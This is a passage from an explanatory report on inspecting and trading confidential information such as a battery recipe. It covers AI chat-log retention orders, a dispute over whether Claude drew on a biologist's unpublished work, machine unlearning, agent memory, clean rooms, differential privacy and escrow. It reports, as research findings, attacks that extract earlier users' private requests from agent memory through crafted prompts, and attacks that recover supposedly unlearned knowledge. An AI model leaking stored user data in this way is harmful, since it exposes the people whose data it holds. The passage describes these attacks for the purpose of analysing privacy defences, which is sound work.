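| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets the customer decide how long to keep chats, and removes deleted ones within 30 days | Exempt |
| API, zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | There was nothing to keep |

Suppose the manufacturer's agent had inspected the recipe in June 2025 through OpenAI's API on a standard contract. OpenAI would have had to keep any notes in which the agent named the additive, even though neither the inventor nor the manufacturer was involved in the lawsuit.

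The order didn't affect Enterprise or zero-retention customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order didn't cover them. Another court could decide otherwise. OpenAI had no records of zero-retention customers' chats, so a court couldn't order it to keep them.

Even that protection covers only the past. In Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell (2007), a federal court in California ordered the search site TorrentSpy to start saving data that had existed only in its servers' working memory. A court could similarly order an AI provider to start logging. If the AI ran inside a TEE, new logging code would at least change the program's fingerprint, so the inventor could notice before sending her recipe.

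A zero-retention contract is also a promise, but it is easier to keep because the provider doesn't have to find and delete anything later. The manufacturer signs it, not the inventor, and it doesn't cover logs on the manufacturer's own computers.

### What OpenAI kept and what the publishers got

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang signed the order confirming this on 9 October. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), the parties had negotiated the change. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from certain flagged accounts.

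Lightcap wrote in October that OpenAI still held some user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI had not given this data to the Times or the court. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived.

The publishers also asked separately for 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reported that OpenAI was fighting an order to hand them over. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, so they predate the order to keep deleted chats. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk,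 because OpenAI itself would anonymise the sample and a protective order would restrict its use. OpenAI filed a formal objection on 24 November 2025, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

Removing names can protect a user's privacy but does little to protect a trade secret. Even after OpenAI deleted the inventor's name, a conversation about the electrode would still contain the additive and the temperature. Her main safeguard would be the protective order, which works much like an NDA.

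### A discovery that matched unpublished work

In the lawsuit, everyone knew the records existed. It is harder to tell whether a company has used information that somebody once showed its AI.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that Claude had found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. In viruses that infect bacteria, they noticed a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Nobody yet knows what the system does, but biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an unusual repeat of this kind.

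Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The team had nicknamed these enzymes "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages, unusually large viruses, in which they occur. It had studied them for four years but had not published its findings.

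Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), his private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He later told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude could also access his Google Drive project files and Slack messages, and that the two findings concerned the same genes in the same viruses (Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası*, 2026).

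Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes this statement and a remark by Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes: "Many of us know about these systems." If so, the finding was less new than the announcement implied, but also easier to reach without Mestre's files.

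Mestre has since stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Anthropic released a longer manuscript on 11 October. In mid-October, outsiders still couldn't compare the two findings in detail because Mestre's work was unpublished.

### What evidence could settle it

Mestre's work could have influenced the search in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

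| Possible explanation | Useful evidence | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned from his chats in training | An outside auditor's search of the training data for his text and the nickname "jumbotrons" | Whether the auditor saw all the data |
| People who had seen his work steered the search | Access logs, and every version of the agents' instructions | What people said outside those records |
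| An agent opened his files during the search | Complete transcripts and records of tool use | Very little, if they really are complete |
| The agents found the pattern in DNA data alone | Repeated searches by a model that can't have seen his work | Whether the original search went the same way |

Anthropic has published some evidence for the last explanation. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that an agent opened Mestre's files and copied the answer.

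The transcript is weaker evidence about training. The agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. A model trained on Mestre's chats might have been more likely to single out this candidate, and its transcript could still show it noticing the repeats for itself. But the pattern is so conspicuous that a model that had never seen his work could also have singled it out. Anthropic denies training on the chats, but outsiders would need the training records to confirm this.

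It would help to know the settings on Mestre's account. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on consumer chats if users allowed it. If his settings didn't allow this, training on his chats would have required a mistake or a breach of policy. If they did, the company's statement would still be a denial that any such training had affected this model.

Mestre could help by showing dated drafts and the exact messages he sent to Claude, which would establish what he knew and what he shared, but not what Anthropic did with it. He also questions the word "autonomous" for reasons that don't depend on copying. In an interview with Anadolu that Sabah republished, he said Anthropic gave the agents a narrow biological problem and data that experts had already processed, so he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude reached it independently. According to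 Bot Mutiny, the technical report says the search ran without human intervention, while people directed the later analysis.

### Why a match proves little

The same question would come up if the battery manufacturer turned down the recipe and launched an electrode with the same additive a year later. Suppose that before the launch, the inventor saw a 10% chance that the manufacturer would copy her. If a copier would certainly use her additive and half of all independent teams would choose it too, the match raises the probability of copying only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%.

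An arbitrary detail is much better evidence. If her document and the manufacturer's process both included a pointless stirring step, perhaps only one independent team in 1,000 would match her on both points. If a copier would always match on both, the probability of copying rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or 99%. In the enzyme dispute, a shared mistake or an odd choice of where a gene begins would be stronger evidence of copying than the shared discovery, because both teams were describing the same viruses.

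The inventor could plant such a detail in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why the usual tests for training data are unconvincing. The tests look for signs that a model finds a text familiar, but nobody knows how familiar the text would have seemed to the same model without that training. Random markers solve this problem:

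1. The inventor writes 1,000 equally plausible versions of a harmless sentence, such as a reference number with different digits.
2. She picks one version at random, puts it in her document and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. Later, she or an auditor measures how likely the new model considers each version.
4. If the model ranks hers first, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,000.

Step 3 requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. A negative result also wouldn't clear the company, because a model can learn from a document without memorizing its reference number.

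A provider can show much more easily that it didn't use something if it prepares before the dispute. It could publish a fingerprint of the full list of its training data before training starts, so that it couldn't quietly change the list afterwards. An auditor would then have to check that the model was really trained on the listed data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to do this using records the developer saves during training.

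According to Sabah, Mestre told Anadolu that AI companies should have clear retention policies, ask for explicit consent, separate the data their models read during use from training data, and let researchers audit which connected services an agent can open. The last two measures would have made his own question much easier to answer.

### Removing a document from a model's weights

If a provider does train on the recipe, deleting the chat no longer removes the recipe from the model. Each document in training slightly changes billions of weights, and later documents change the same weights again. No particular group of weights contains the recipe, so nobody can delete it like a file.

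The dependable remedy is to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. The ideal outcome is a model that behaves just as if it had never seen the document. A simple method changes the weights *w* to minimise:

*L*(keep, *w*) − λ*L*(forget, *w*)

*L* measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. The first term keeps its predictions good on ordinary text, while the second makes them worse on the text it should forget. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the model retains the recipe, and if it is too large, the model loses other knowledge of chemistry.

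A model that no longer outputs the recipe may still contain it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, and many people do it just to run a model on cheaper hardware. Models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when the unlearning method tried to preserve their other abilities. After the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits (16 possible values), they retained 83%.

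This can happen because unlearning makes only small changes. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and quantization then rounds the weight to the nearest tenth. Both numbers round to 0.4, so quantization undoes the change.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a different attack in which they retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others that nobody could infer from the first group. This recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. Their results also suggest that tests overstate how well unlearning works when researchers teach a model new facts just before removing them, because facts from its original training are harder to remove.

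Both attacks require the model's weights. A manufacturer that can only chat with the model can't carry them out, but the provider can, and so can anybody if the provider releases the weights. The experiments also tried to remove large bodies of knowledge, whereas a single recipe that appeared once in training might leave nothing anyone could recover. The inventor can't count on this, because an agent may repeat the recipe many times in its notes and reasoning, and models memorise repeated text more readily.

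Keeping text out of training works better than removing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the information if it was in their context window. This is useful for inspection, because an agent can judge the recipe by reading it in context, without any company having to train on it.

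### Agents that keep notes

Many agents save notes between sessions. These notes are easier to delete than knowledge in a model's weights, but finding all of them is difficult. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads the recipe on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday it uses the summary to assess another supplier and writes, "Expensive ceramic coating unnecessary, cheaper fix exists." On Wednesday the manufacturer declines the recipe and deletes every note that names the additive. Tuesday's note survives because it doesn't name the additive, and the engineers can still learn from it what kind of solution to look for.

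An agent's memory often also includes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that the agent can find related notes. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. The additive and the temperature would easily fit into 32 tokens, so the recipe would still be recoverable if the readable notes were deleted but the embeddings were kept.

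Other users may also be able to retrieve what an agent has stored. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), Bo Wang and colleagues extracted earlier users' private requests from a healthcare agent and a shopping agent by sending them carefully worded prompts. The agents looked up the old requests and included them in their answers, so the researchers didn't need to break into the database.

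Software can track the copies by labelling each note with the documents that influenced it. If the deal fails, the software deletes everything with the recipe's label, including Tuesday's note about the coating. But because of label creep, deleting one recipe after a few months of work might remove much of what the agent knows.

A safer method is to copy the agent's memory before the inspection and let the agent work only with the copy. If the manufacturer declines, the software discards the copy and the agent carries on with its original memory, so nobody has to search for notes about the recipe. The agent must not send messages, save files elsewhere or do other work in the meantime, since restoring its memory wouldn't undo any of that. In Mestre's case, restoring the memory would not have affected his Google Drive and Slack, or any copies the provider had already made.

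## Data clean rooms: analysis without handing over the data

In a data clean room, the buyer can ask questions about the seller's records but receives only the answers, so it has no records to delete. Advertisers, publishers and retailers already use clean rooms to compare customer lists they don't want to show each other. Clean rooms are built for tables, so they wouldn't help the battery inventor sell her recipe. But she might also have a table worth selling, such as the results of 5,000 charging tests.

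### From two tables to one answer

AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule*, part of the manual for the clean rooms run by Amazon's cloud business, gives an example with a manufacturer and one of its retailers. The manufacturer wants to understand why customers return its products. The retailer has the records but won't share them customer by customer. They proceed like this:

1. The manufacturer opens a collaboration and invites the retailer. Both switch on a log of all queries.
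2. Each company registers a table, one of sales and one of returns. The tables stay in the companies' own storage, and the clean room only refers to them.
3. The retailer attaches a rule to its table. The manufacturer may count customers and add up or average their returns, and may group the results by state, product line and a few other columns.
4. The rule allows matching on hashed email addresses. A hash is a fingerprint of a text, and the same address always has the same hash, so the clean room can find customers who appear in both tables. The hashes themselves never appear in a result.
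5. The retailer requires every query to match its table against the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer can't study the retailer's other customers. Each row of a result must also cover at least 100 customers.
6. The manufacturer asks for the number of returns and matching customers in each state. The clean room drops any state with fewer than 100 such customers and delivers the rest.
7. Both companies read the log, and the retailer checks that the query was one they had agreed on.

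The rule limits the query's form, but nobody approves the query before it runs, and the retailer reads it only afterwards. AWS also offers a custom rule that lets owners approve each query in advance. Snowflake, another cloud data company, builds its clean rooms mainly around templates, which are permitted queries where the analyst can fill in only certain blanks.

Someone can work out a hashed email address by hashing likely addresses and looking for a match, so a clean room's limits on queries and results matter much more than the hashing.

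### What the settings allow

The companies choose those limits, and the range is wide.

| Setting | Strict choice | Loose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Results in AWS | Only counts, totals and averages | A list of individual matching records |
| Smallest group in AWS | Up to 100,000 people | 2 people, or no minimum for chosen columns |
| Queries in AWS's custom rule | Only those the owner has approved | Any query from a chosen account |
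| Queries in Snowflake | Only templates | Free-form queries as well |
| Random noise in Snowflake | On | Off, to save money |

A minimum of two people gives almost no protection, because a company could ask for the average spending of two customers, one of whom is its own employee, and work out what the other spent. AWS also lets data owners permit more complicated formulas inside a total, but its *Minimum aggregation thresholds* warns that these could isolate a small group. According to *Privacy-Preserving Techniques and Clean Room Results*, LiveRamp's customers pick the minimum for their clean rooms, and it applies if whoever wrote the query has ticked a box.

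Some mistakes in running a clean room are hard to notice. An administrator at a company using Snowflake can suspend the background task that manages random noise. Snowflake warns in its manual that if a colleague later switches noise on for one clean room, it "will appear to work, but will no longer be secure".

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in a blog post that data clean rooms (DCRs) "are not rooms" and "do not clean data". They added that "by default, most services that provide DCRs are not privacy preserving", and that many initially give both parties full access to all the data. A clean room is also one more place from which data can leak. If it doesn't require two-factor authentication, a simple phishing attack could expose millions of people's data. A company that discloses data unlawfully is just as liable if it does so through a clean room.

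The FTC staff post appeared on 13 November 2024, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises*. AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* pointed out that a staff post isn't an enforcement action and that no commissioner had signed it. The post names no clean room provider and gives no figures for how many have unsafe defaults. By default, AWS blocks all queries on a table until its owner attaches a rule, but the custom rule with a minimum group size lets queries filter on every column unless the owner restricts this.

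The FTC has since acted on a clean room company, but in a merger case. In October 2026, it set conditions on the purchase of LiveRamp by Publicis, an advertising group (FTC, 2026). Publicis has to give rivals equal access for five years and keep LiveRamp running as a neutral platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC clears Publicis’ LiveRamp deal with five years of equal access*). The agreement, which the commissioners voted 2–0 to put out for public comment, is partly meant to protect customer information (EconoTimes, 2026, *FTC Opens 30-Day Review of Publicis-LiveRamp Deal Safeguards*). An advertising agency that puts its clients' customer data into LiveRamp's clean room now has to trust a competitor's subsidiary, much as the inventor would if the manufacturer owned the data centre.

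The commission also continues to pursue companies that sell sensitive data by other means. In May 2026, it finalised a settlement that bans the data broker Kochava from selling sensitive location data without consumers' consent, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Even a sensible minimum leaves a gap. Suppose a shop lets a partner ask for total spending by any group of at least 50 customers:

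- 1,000 customers spent $52,300 in total.
- The same customers without Jane, 999 people, spent $52,180.

Both groups are far above the minimum, and each answer is harmless on its own. But the difference between the two answers is $120, the amount Jane spent. This is called a differencing attack. Raising the minimum to 500 wouldn't help, since both groups would still pass.

AWS's *Considerations and limitations* gives a similar example with salaries and acknowledges that a minimum group size doesn't prevent it. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) cites a 1979 result that if a database enforces a minimum group size but gives exact answers, an analyst who knows nothing about its contents can still learn much about individuals.

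Even if the shop forbids queries that filter by name, the partner might single Jane out by her postcode and age. Or it might run a query on its own list of 1,000 customers, delete Jane from the list, run the query again and compare the results.

The clean room could instead compare each result with earlier ones and block those that are too similar. Google does this in Ads Data Hub, where advertisers analyse how people responded to their ads. Google's *Difference checks* gives the example of a campaign with 400 users in one query and 402 in the next. But harmless queries fail too. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* now describes this method as a legacy option that often removes a lot of data unpredictably, and lists random noise as an alternative.

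### How much noise hides one person

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise with a precise guarantee. For any possible answer, and any person in the data:

P(answer with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it)

P is the probability of getting that answer, and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, no one's data affects the answers, so the table is useless. If ε is 1, no answer is more than about 2.7 times as likely with Jane's data as without it.

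In the shop example, the clean room first caps how much any customer can add to a total, say at $200. It then draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the total. The average size of this number, ignoring its sign, is the cap divided by ε, or $200 when ε = 1.

The partner might now receive $52,150 for all 1,000 customers and $52,390 without Jane, which would suggest that Jane spent minus $240. The noise changes the difference between the two answers by $300 on average, so it hides Jane's $120. The total for 1,000 customers is still accurate to within about 0.4%.

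Smaller groups are less fortunate, because the noise depends on the cap and ε but not on the size of the group:

| Group | True total | Average error if ε = 1 | Average error if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers | $52,300 | $200 (0.4%) | $2,000 (3.8%) |
| 50 customers | $2,615 | $200 (7.6%) | $2,000 (76%) |

The cap also makes totals too low if many customers spend heavily, because a customer who spent $900 counts as $200. Raising the cap to $900 would count that customer's spending in full but make the noise 4.5 times as large.

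Repeated questions are another problem. If the partner asked each question 100 times and averaged the answers, the error in the difference would shrink to about $30, and the $120 would be visible again. Clean rooms therefore have a privacy budget. Every query uses up some ε, and the partner can't ask any more once the budget is gone. A total budget of 1 allows one query with ε = 1, or ten with ε = 0.1, each with ten times as much noise as the single query.

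The strength of the protection again depends on the settings. According to AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput*, owners can set the budget from 1 to 20. At 20, the formula allows an answer to be up to 485 million times as likely with Jane's data as without it, which guarantees practically nothing, though the actual leak may be much smaller. Owners can also have the budget refill every month. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* warns that this puts no limit on how much information gets out if the partner keeps querying the same rows.

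AWS doesn't allow a minimum group size and differential privacy on the same table, so the owner has to choose between them. An owner who chooses the minimum group size because it is easier to understand remains exposed to differencing.

Noise can make results much less accurate. In an example from Google, it changes the number of times people saw an ad from 142 to 182, an error of 28%, but changes another count only from 99 to 98. Google's *Noise injection* explains that the system flags a result when the scale of the noise is more than 5% of the result, and suggests using longer periods or broader groups. Such errors are acceptable for a company choosing between advertising campaigns, but less so for one looking for a small effect in a small group.

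### Secrets that are not about one person

Differential privacy hides what each person or record adds to a result, but not the result itself, which may be what a seller wants to be paid for.

Suppose the inventor puts her 5,000 charging tests, 500 for each of ten additives, into a clean room that lets the manufacturer ask for the average battery life by additive. Every group would pass a minimum size of 100 tests. Noise strong enough to hide any single test would barely change an average over 500 of them, so the best additive would stand out. The manufacturer would learn the invention even though the clean room had worked as configured.

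She therefore has to decide which questions are safe, and no standard privacy setting can make that decision. She could forbid grouping by additive and allow only the overall number of tests, the range of temperatures and the share of tests with missing measurements. The manufacturer would then learn something about the quality of her data, but not whether the data would be useful to it.

The FTC post describes a sale that clean rooms already support, in which two companies compare their customer lists and one then buys only the records that fill gaps in its own profiles. The buyer can find out which records match without getting the seller's whole list. But the post notes that this protects the companies' business interests, not the people in the records, and can make those people easier to track.

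### Testing a dataset before paying for it

If a buyer wants data to train a model, it can measure directly how much the data helps. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (2020) describes the ideal test, which is to train the model with and without the new data and compare the results:

value of the data = score after training on it − score before

Suppose the manufacturer has a model that predicts which cells will fail early, and its predictions are correct for 80% of the manufacturer's test cells. Training the model on the inventor's data raises that to 86%. The manufacturer can work out how much money that improvement is worth without having the data.

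This partly solves the buyer's inspection paradox, because a score is a poor substitute for a dataset. A manufacturer that learns 5,000 measurements would improve its model still doesn't have the measurements, whereas if it learned that one of 1,000 additives works, it might be able to find that additive on its own.

Instead of using a clean room, sellers often provide a free sample, which gives away more. In an experiment in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022), a buyer who received 5% of the data could train a model with about 60% accuracy. A buyer who also had a public dataset reached 75%.

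If the manufacturer runs the test, the inventor has to hand over her data. If she runs it, she needs the manufacturer's model and test cells, and she could report a false score or train on the test answers. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) uses multi-party computation so that neither side has to reveal anything except the score.

The method splits every private number into random shares. To share the number 37, the inventor's computer might keep 812 and send −775 to the manufacturer's. The real system uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so neither share alone reveals anything about 37. To add shared numbers, each computer adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers need matching random numbers, which a third party called the dealer prepares in advance. The dealer never sees the data, but it has to prepare the numbers honestly and not collude with either side.

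Training a model this way is extremely slow. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a four-layer network took more than 3.5 hours to train, with weaker protection against cheating. They avoid full training by estimating how the model's answers would change if it learned from the data. The estimate relies on a theory that treats the effect of small changes in a model's weights as roughly proportional to their size. With this shortcut, the system took about two hours to value one batch of data for a large transformer, the type of model behind current language models.

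Two hours is short compared with negotiating a contract, but a dataset may contain many batches. The score is also only an estimate of what training would achieve, and private estimates of this kind can mislead. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) compared its method of choosing a partner's data without seeing it with simpler strategies in three tests. The method did better in one, about as well in another and worse in the third.

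SecDVA also makes the seller commit to the dataset cryptographically, so that she can't test good data and deliver something else. It does this about a thousand times more efficiently than earlier systems. Ensuring that she is paid on delivery requires another mechanism. The manufacturer could also cheat, by choosing test cells on which her data doesn't help and using the low score to argue for a lower price. She could prevent this by fixing the price before the test, so that a low score would only stop the manufacturer from buying the data.

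Running the test inside a TEE would be much faster, but Wang and colleagues reject TEEs, partly because both sides would have to trust the hardware's maker. Their design requires trust in the dealer instead, which may be easier to arrange because the dealer holds none of the secrets and can finish its work before anyone enters data.

### Models inside the clean room

Clean rooms now run more than simple queries. AWS lets approved Python programs analyse the combined tables, and offers "lookalike" models, which find the people in one company's data who most resemble those on another company's list. Snowflake lets templates call custom code, including machine learning models. In April 2026, it announced clean rooms in which several companies can collaborate (Snowflake, 2026). AI agents are also a reason for buying clean-room businesses. PPC Land's *Publicis buys LiveRamp for $2.5 billion in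 agentic AI data play* reported Publicis's argument that most firms' agents lack the data they need.

These additions make it harder to review what leaves the clean room. The retailer in the AWS example can read a short query and see that it produces one total per state. A lookalike model produces a set of people rather than a total, and a custom program might hide a customer's details in its output.

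A company could also run a language model in a clean room and have it read a secret document. That would be close to a buyer agent that forgets, but the usual clean-room protections wouldn't work. For example, requiring a minimum group size doesn't protect a single recipe.

Differential privacy could still be used here, but it would make the agent's answers much less accurate. Suppose the agent answers only yes or no, and ε = 1 limits how much the answer can change when a good recipe replaces a useless one. A yes can then be at most 2.7 times as likely for the good recipe as for the useless one. If the agent is equally reliable on both kinds of recipe, it can be right at most 73% of the time, however capable it is. To be right 90% of the time, it would need an ε of about 2.2. Noise works well for a table because the buyer wants to know about the group and not about Jane, but a recipe buyer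 wants to know about the one record that the noise is supposed to hide.

The guarantees for an inspecting agent must therefore come from other sources, such as a narrow output and the hardware the agent runs on. They are weaker than those of a well-chosen privacy budget, especially if the agent may explain itself in free text. In return, the agent can judge something nobody has put into a table and answer questions nobody thought of beforehand. For example, a clean room can count how many tests an electrode survived but can't judge the inventor's explanation of why it survived.

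The inventor could use both. Before any sealed inspection of the recipe, she could let the manufacturer measure how much the data from her charging tests improves its model, with the additives' names removed and the number of trials capped.

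## Escrow and cryptographic exchange: who moves first

Once the manufacturer has decided to buy the recipe, whichever side goes first takes a risk. The inventor may take the payment and send nothing, or the manufacturer may take the recipe and never pay. *Secure Exchange of Digital Goods in a Decentralized Data Marketplace* (2019) lists both risks and a third, that the seller delivers false or incomplete information. Computer scientists call a swap that rules out the first two a fair exchange. Escrow mainly addresses those two and does much less to help a buyer judge the goods.

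### Holding the money

In payment escrow, the buyer deposits the price with a third party, who pays the seller once the goods arrive. Someone who buys a used machine this way usually has a few days to inspect it and must send it back to get a refund. This doesn't work for a recipe, because the manufacturer could get its $300,000 back and still know the additive.

If the manufacturer has no right to reject the recipe, it has to pay for something it hasn't seen. The escrow agent therefore needs a release condition other than the manufacturer's satisfaction, such as a favourable verdict from a sealed inspection.

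### Holding the source code

Software customers use escrow in case their supplier goes out of business. Suppliers normally deliver a program in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read or repair. The readable version, the source code, is a trade secret, so the supplier deposits it with an escrow agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the most common arrangement gives customers access in certain circumstances, though a lender may also want access if the supplier defaults on a loan.

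Escrow London's *Two Party Multi Beneficiary Escrow Agreement* requires the software company Zandent to upload its source code within 30 days, along with the passwords and instructions needed to build the program. Zandent must also deposit major updates within 30 days. A customer can get the code if Zandent becomes insolvent, closes the relevant business, or seriously neglects its duty to provide updates or technical support.

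To get the code, the customer swears a declaration that one of these events has happened, and Escrow London sends Zandent a copy. If Zandent doesn't object within 28 days, Escrow London releases the code once the customer has signed a confidentiality undertaking. If Zandent objects, the two sides have 30 days to agree before a disputes procedure begins. Even if Zandent loses, it gets another 28 days to put things right.

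Escrow London's standard test checks only that the deposit contains source code, is readable and free of viruses, and has the file size Zandent stated. Under the agreement, Escrow London isn't liable for determining whether the code works or is complete, and it doesn't have to check whether the customer's declaration is true. Either side can pay for more thorough tests.

Escrow agents also accept secrets like the inventor's. Escode offers escrow agreements for industrial formulas and manufacturing processes. For software, it sells a service that builds the program from the deposit in a clean environment, which is much better evidence than a matching file size. The equivalent test for the recipe would be to have somebody follow it to make an electrode.

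Once the code is released, the agreement with Zandent relies on customers' promises. Customers may use the code only to maintain their own software, and when their licence ends they must return all copies or certify in writing that they have destroyed them. Zandent can't check the certificate any better than the inventor could check the manufacturer's word.

### Why two parties need a third

No sequence of messages between the inventor and the manufacturer can replace an escrow agent. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, credit Even and Yacobi with proving this in 1980.

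The proof starts from the assumption that a fair sequence of messages exists. At some point, the inventor must send the message that gives the manufacturer enough information to know the recipe. Since she doesn't trust the manufacturer, she will send that message only if she already has the money. But then she could stop just before sending it and keep the money while the manufacturer still lacks the recipe, so the sequence isn't fair. Sending the recipe and the money in small parts would reduce the amount at risk, but the name of a single additive is hard to split into useful parts.

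The third party doesn't have to handle every sale. In what Pagnia and colleagues call an optimistic protocol, the inventor encrypts the recipe and sends it to the manufacturer, with a copy of the key that only the third party can unlock. The manufacturer then pays, and the inventor sends the key. The third party steps in only if she doesn't send it. The weakness is that she may have encrypted something other than the recipe. The third party can then prove that she cheated but can't produce the recipe.

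A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, can also be the third party. It can hold money until somebody meets a condition written in a short program. The proof still holds, because both sides trust the ledger to follow its rules and stay available. The ledger can check simple conditions reliably, but it can't assess a recipe's quality while keeping the recipe private.

### Checks that leak

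If the third party also judges the goods, somebody has to tell it what to look for. Pagnia and colleagues consider letting each side supply a program that checks the other's item. But the manufacturer could supply a program that sends the recipe to its own engineers and then reports that the recipe failed. The exchange would stop, and the manufacturer would have the recipe without paying for it.

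Reading the program beforehand might not help, because a programmer can hide harmful steps in innocent-looking code. Pagnia and colleagues prefer to run it in a sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions and stops any check that takes too long. But some checks need outside information. For example, someone testing a digital coin has to ask the bank whether its owner has already spent it. In such cases one can only limit how much information leaves the sandbox, as with an inspecting AI.

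Sellers can exploit the check too. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer who wants a text on a certain subject writes a program that checks for keywords. A seller who sees the program can string the keywords together into a worthless text that passes.

Pagnia and colleagues also point out that one third party could judge the items and another could carry out the swap. A TEE could therefore do the inspection while a bank or a blockchain handled the payment.

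### Buying a Sudoku solution

Sometimes the seller can prove that the goods pass a test before the buyer pays. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way to do this in 2011 and called it a zero-knowledge contingent payment. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In February 2016, Maxwell used the method to buy the solution to a 16 × 16 Sudoku from the programmer Sean Bowe for 0.10 bitcoin. Bowe was at a conference in Barbados and Maxwell was in California. Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016) describes the steps:

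1. The buyer writes a program that tests whether a solution is correct. This requires only the rules of Sudoku.
2. The buyer prepares some starting numbers that the proof system needs and sends them to the seller.
3. The seller encrypts the solution with a random key and computes the key's fingerprint.
4. The seller sends the encrypted solution and the fingerprint, with a proof that the solution passes the test and that the fingerprint belongs to the right key.
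5. The buyer checks the proof and posts a payment on the Bitcoin blockchain. The seller can collect it only by publishing a key with that fingerprint.
6. The seller publishes the key and gets the money. The buyer uses the key to decrypt the solution.

If the seller never collects, the buyer can reclaim the money after 100 blocks, or about 17 hours. Anyone can see the published key, but it is useless without the encrypted solution, which only the buyer has. The seller also has to sign for the payment, so a stranger who sees the key can't claim the money first. Making the proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a few milliseconds.

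### What the buyer could learn for free

Step 2 contained a mistake. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) explains that a dishonest buyer can choose starting numbers that make the proof leak part of the solution. Maxwell had reasoned that the buyer could safely choose these numbers because only the buyer needed to believe the proof, and letting the buyer choose them does stop the seller from faking a proof.

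Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues built such an attack against Bowe's software in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*. Inside the proof, each cell of the puzzle has a separate yes-or-no value for every number it could contain. The attackers set nearly all the starting numbers to zero, leaving only those connected to one of these values. The seller's proof then revealed whether, say, the top left cell contained a 7. The seller's software checked its own proof before sending it, but the rigged proof passed.

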